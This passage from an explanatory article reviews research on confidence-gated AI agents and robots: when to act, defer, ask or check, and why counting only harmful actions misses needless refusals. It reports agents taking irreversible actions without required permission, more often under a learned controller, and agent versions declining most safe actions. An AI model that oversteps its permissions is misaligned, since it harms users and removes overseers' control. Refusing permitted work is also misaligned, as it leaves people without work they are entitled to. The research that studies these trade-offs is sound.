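| AppWorld, AMV-Guard | 7.9% | 70.5% | 57.4% |

On ToolSandbox, the gate blocked every harmful action and no safe ones, excluding cases where the agent had planned the wrong action or misunderstood the request. With those cases included, 7% of runs still did harm. On AppWorld, the gate blocked about three in ten safe actions, and the agent completed 28% of its tasks, compared with 35.5% when it always acted.

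The gate depends heavily on well-calibrated credences. Using the agent's unadjusted confidence, it let 99% of ToolSandbox proposals through, and 66% of all proposals were harmful. After the researchers calibrated the confidence on earlier cases, the same limits let no harmful action through. The gate also depends on the losses someone enters. Another test changed only the size of the loss for the same action and evidence. At the highest loss, the gate let no harmful action through, but at the middle loss it let harmful actions through in 64% of cases, as often as a version that ignored the stakes.

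### What strict thresholds withhold from robots

Robots that act on uncertain predictions can use the same kind of rule. Gaus, Charaja and Haeufle (2026), in *Confidence-Gated Robot Autonomy*, studied a system that recognizes what a person is doing and then either acts or defers to a safe fallback. They set the threshold according to how bad an error would be compared with deferring. The best policy was to act on every prediction when errors were minor, and to defer more often as errors became more serious.

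On one set of first-person videos, the system was wrong 36.5% of the time. Acting only on the 10% of predictions it was most confident about cut the error rate to 19.9%, but the system then withheld 90 of every 100 predictions, including about 56 that were correct. An error rate of 19.9% is still high enough that acting on these predictions beats deferring, on average, only if an error is less than about five times as bad as a deferral.

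In a simple navigation simulation, the collision rate rose from 7% to 35% as the researchers let the robot act on more of its predictions. Seven methods of measuring uncertainty agreed on nearly every decision to act or defer when each allowed the same share of actions, so the choice of method hardly mattered.

When the researchers changed the fallback from waiting safely to driving straight ahead, collisions rose substantially, so deferring is cautious only if the fallback is safe. The system was also more confident about kinds of activity it had never seen (74% on average) than about kinds it knew (66%), so raising a threshold on that confidence would have removed familiar cases before unfamiliar ones.

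### A controller that hardly ever asks

In *Agents' Last Doubt*, Liu, Jiao and colleagues (2026) tried to learn the right choice from experience. An ordinary record of an agent's work shows only what happened after the action it took. So they copied a simulation at 1,036 decision points, forced the agent to take each available type of action (asking the user, searching for information, making a reversible change, or making an irreversible one), and let it finish the task. They then trained a small model, called a controller, to predict the results and steer a larger agent toward the best type of action.

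The controller raised the agents' average scores on unfamiliar tasks by 0.02 to 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1. For two of the three agents tested, the gain could be due to chance once the researchers accounted for similarities between tasks. With the controller, agents also took irreversible actions without the required permission more often in every evaluation that reported such actions. Liu and colleagues therefore describe the gain as an improvement in competence, not safety.

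The controller chose to ask the user in fewer than 1% of decisions. Almost half of the value it missed was in situations where asking would have been best. The researchers also built 24 pairs of cases with a missing fact. In one case of each pair, a search of the environment would find the fact, and in the other, only the user knew it. The controller preferred searching to asking every time, so it got none of the pairs right.

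Its scoring may explain part of this. An unauthorized irreversible action lost 1 point, the same amount that completing the task earned, while the ratio in the account example is 19 to 1. But doubling the penalty made no clear difference in offline tests, so a better-chosen penalty might not have been enough. The training data were also noisy. When the researchers repeated the simulations, the best action changed at 345 of 725 decision points.

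The controller returned control to the agent after proposing the same type of action three times in a row. Without this rule, it overrode the agent at 93% of decision points, and the score fell below the agent's score when it worked alone.

### What a count of harmful actions misses

An agent that declines everything never takes a harmful action, so counting harmful actions doesn't show whether an agent acts when it should. Wang and colleagues tested two versions of their gate that let no harmful actions through but differed in how many safe actions they carried out. The first considered only one check at a time. When no single check could change the decision, it ran none and declined, so it dismissed weak reasons individually before collecting them. It carried out 17% of the safe actions. The second version also considered pairs of checks, and it carried out all the safe actions.

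Ranking policies by harm count can also put them in the wrong order. Wang and colleagues compared several policies on 2,000 artificial cases where checks differed in cost and reliability. The total loss in the last column includes the cost of the checks.

| Policy | Harmful actions | Cases completed safely | Total loss per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run every available check | 0.55% | 84.1% | 0.890 |
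| Choose the checks in advance | 1.10% | 77.4% | 0.455 |
| Choose each check after seeing the last result | 1.20% | 81.5% | 0.424 |
| Best possible policy with the same information | 1.70% | 81.4% | 0.381 |

The best of the four policies did the most harm, so an evaluator who looked only at harm would have ranked it last. Preventing the last few harmful actions would have required more checking than the harm justified.

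Withheld actions are harder to count than harmful ones. The simplest measure is the share of safe actions the agent carried out, but an agent that always acts scores 100%, so an evaluator also has to report the harm the agent caused. The measure also relies on facts the agent couldn't see. Declining to ship to an address that may be out of date can be the correct decision even if the address turns out to be right. To find actions the agent wrongly withheld, the evaluator has to compare it with the best policy that has the same information, as the last row of the table does.

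Tests still need to count harms. Wang and colleagues cite *AgentAbstain*'s observation that agents sometimes take an irreversible action and only afterwards recognize that they should have declined. But a test that counts only harms can't show whether Claude, for example, follows the warnings in Anthropic's constitution against needless refusing and checking.

Suppose two versions of the account agent handle the 252 accounts in the earlier example that had five signs, and neither can freeze an account or learn anything more. The first version deletes them all and the second deletes none. If the log records only deletions and complaints, the second version looks safer, although it made the worse choice. If the log also records the agent's credence each time it held back, the evaluator can see that the second version declined to act 252 times when its credence was 96.4%.
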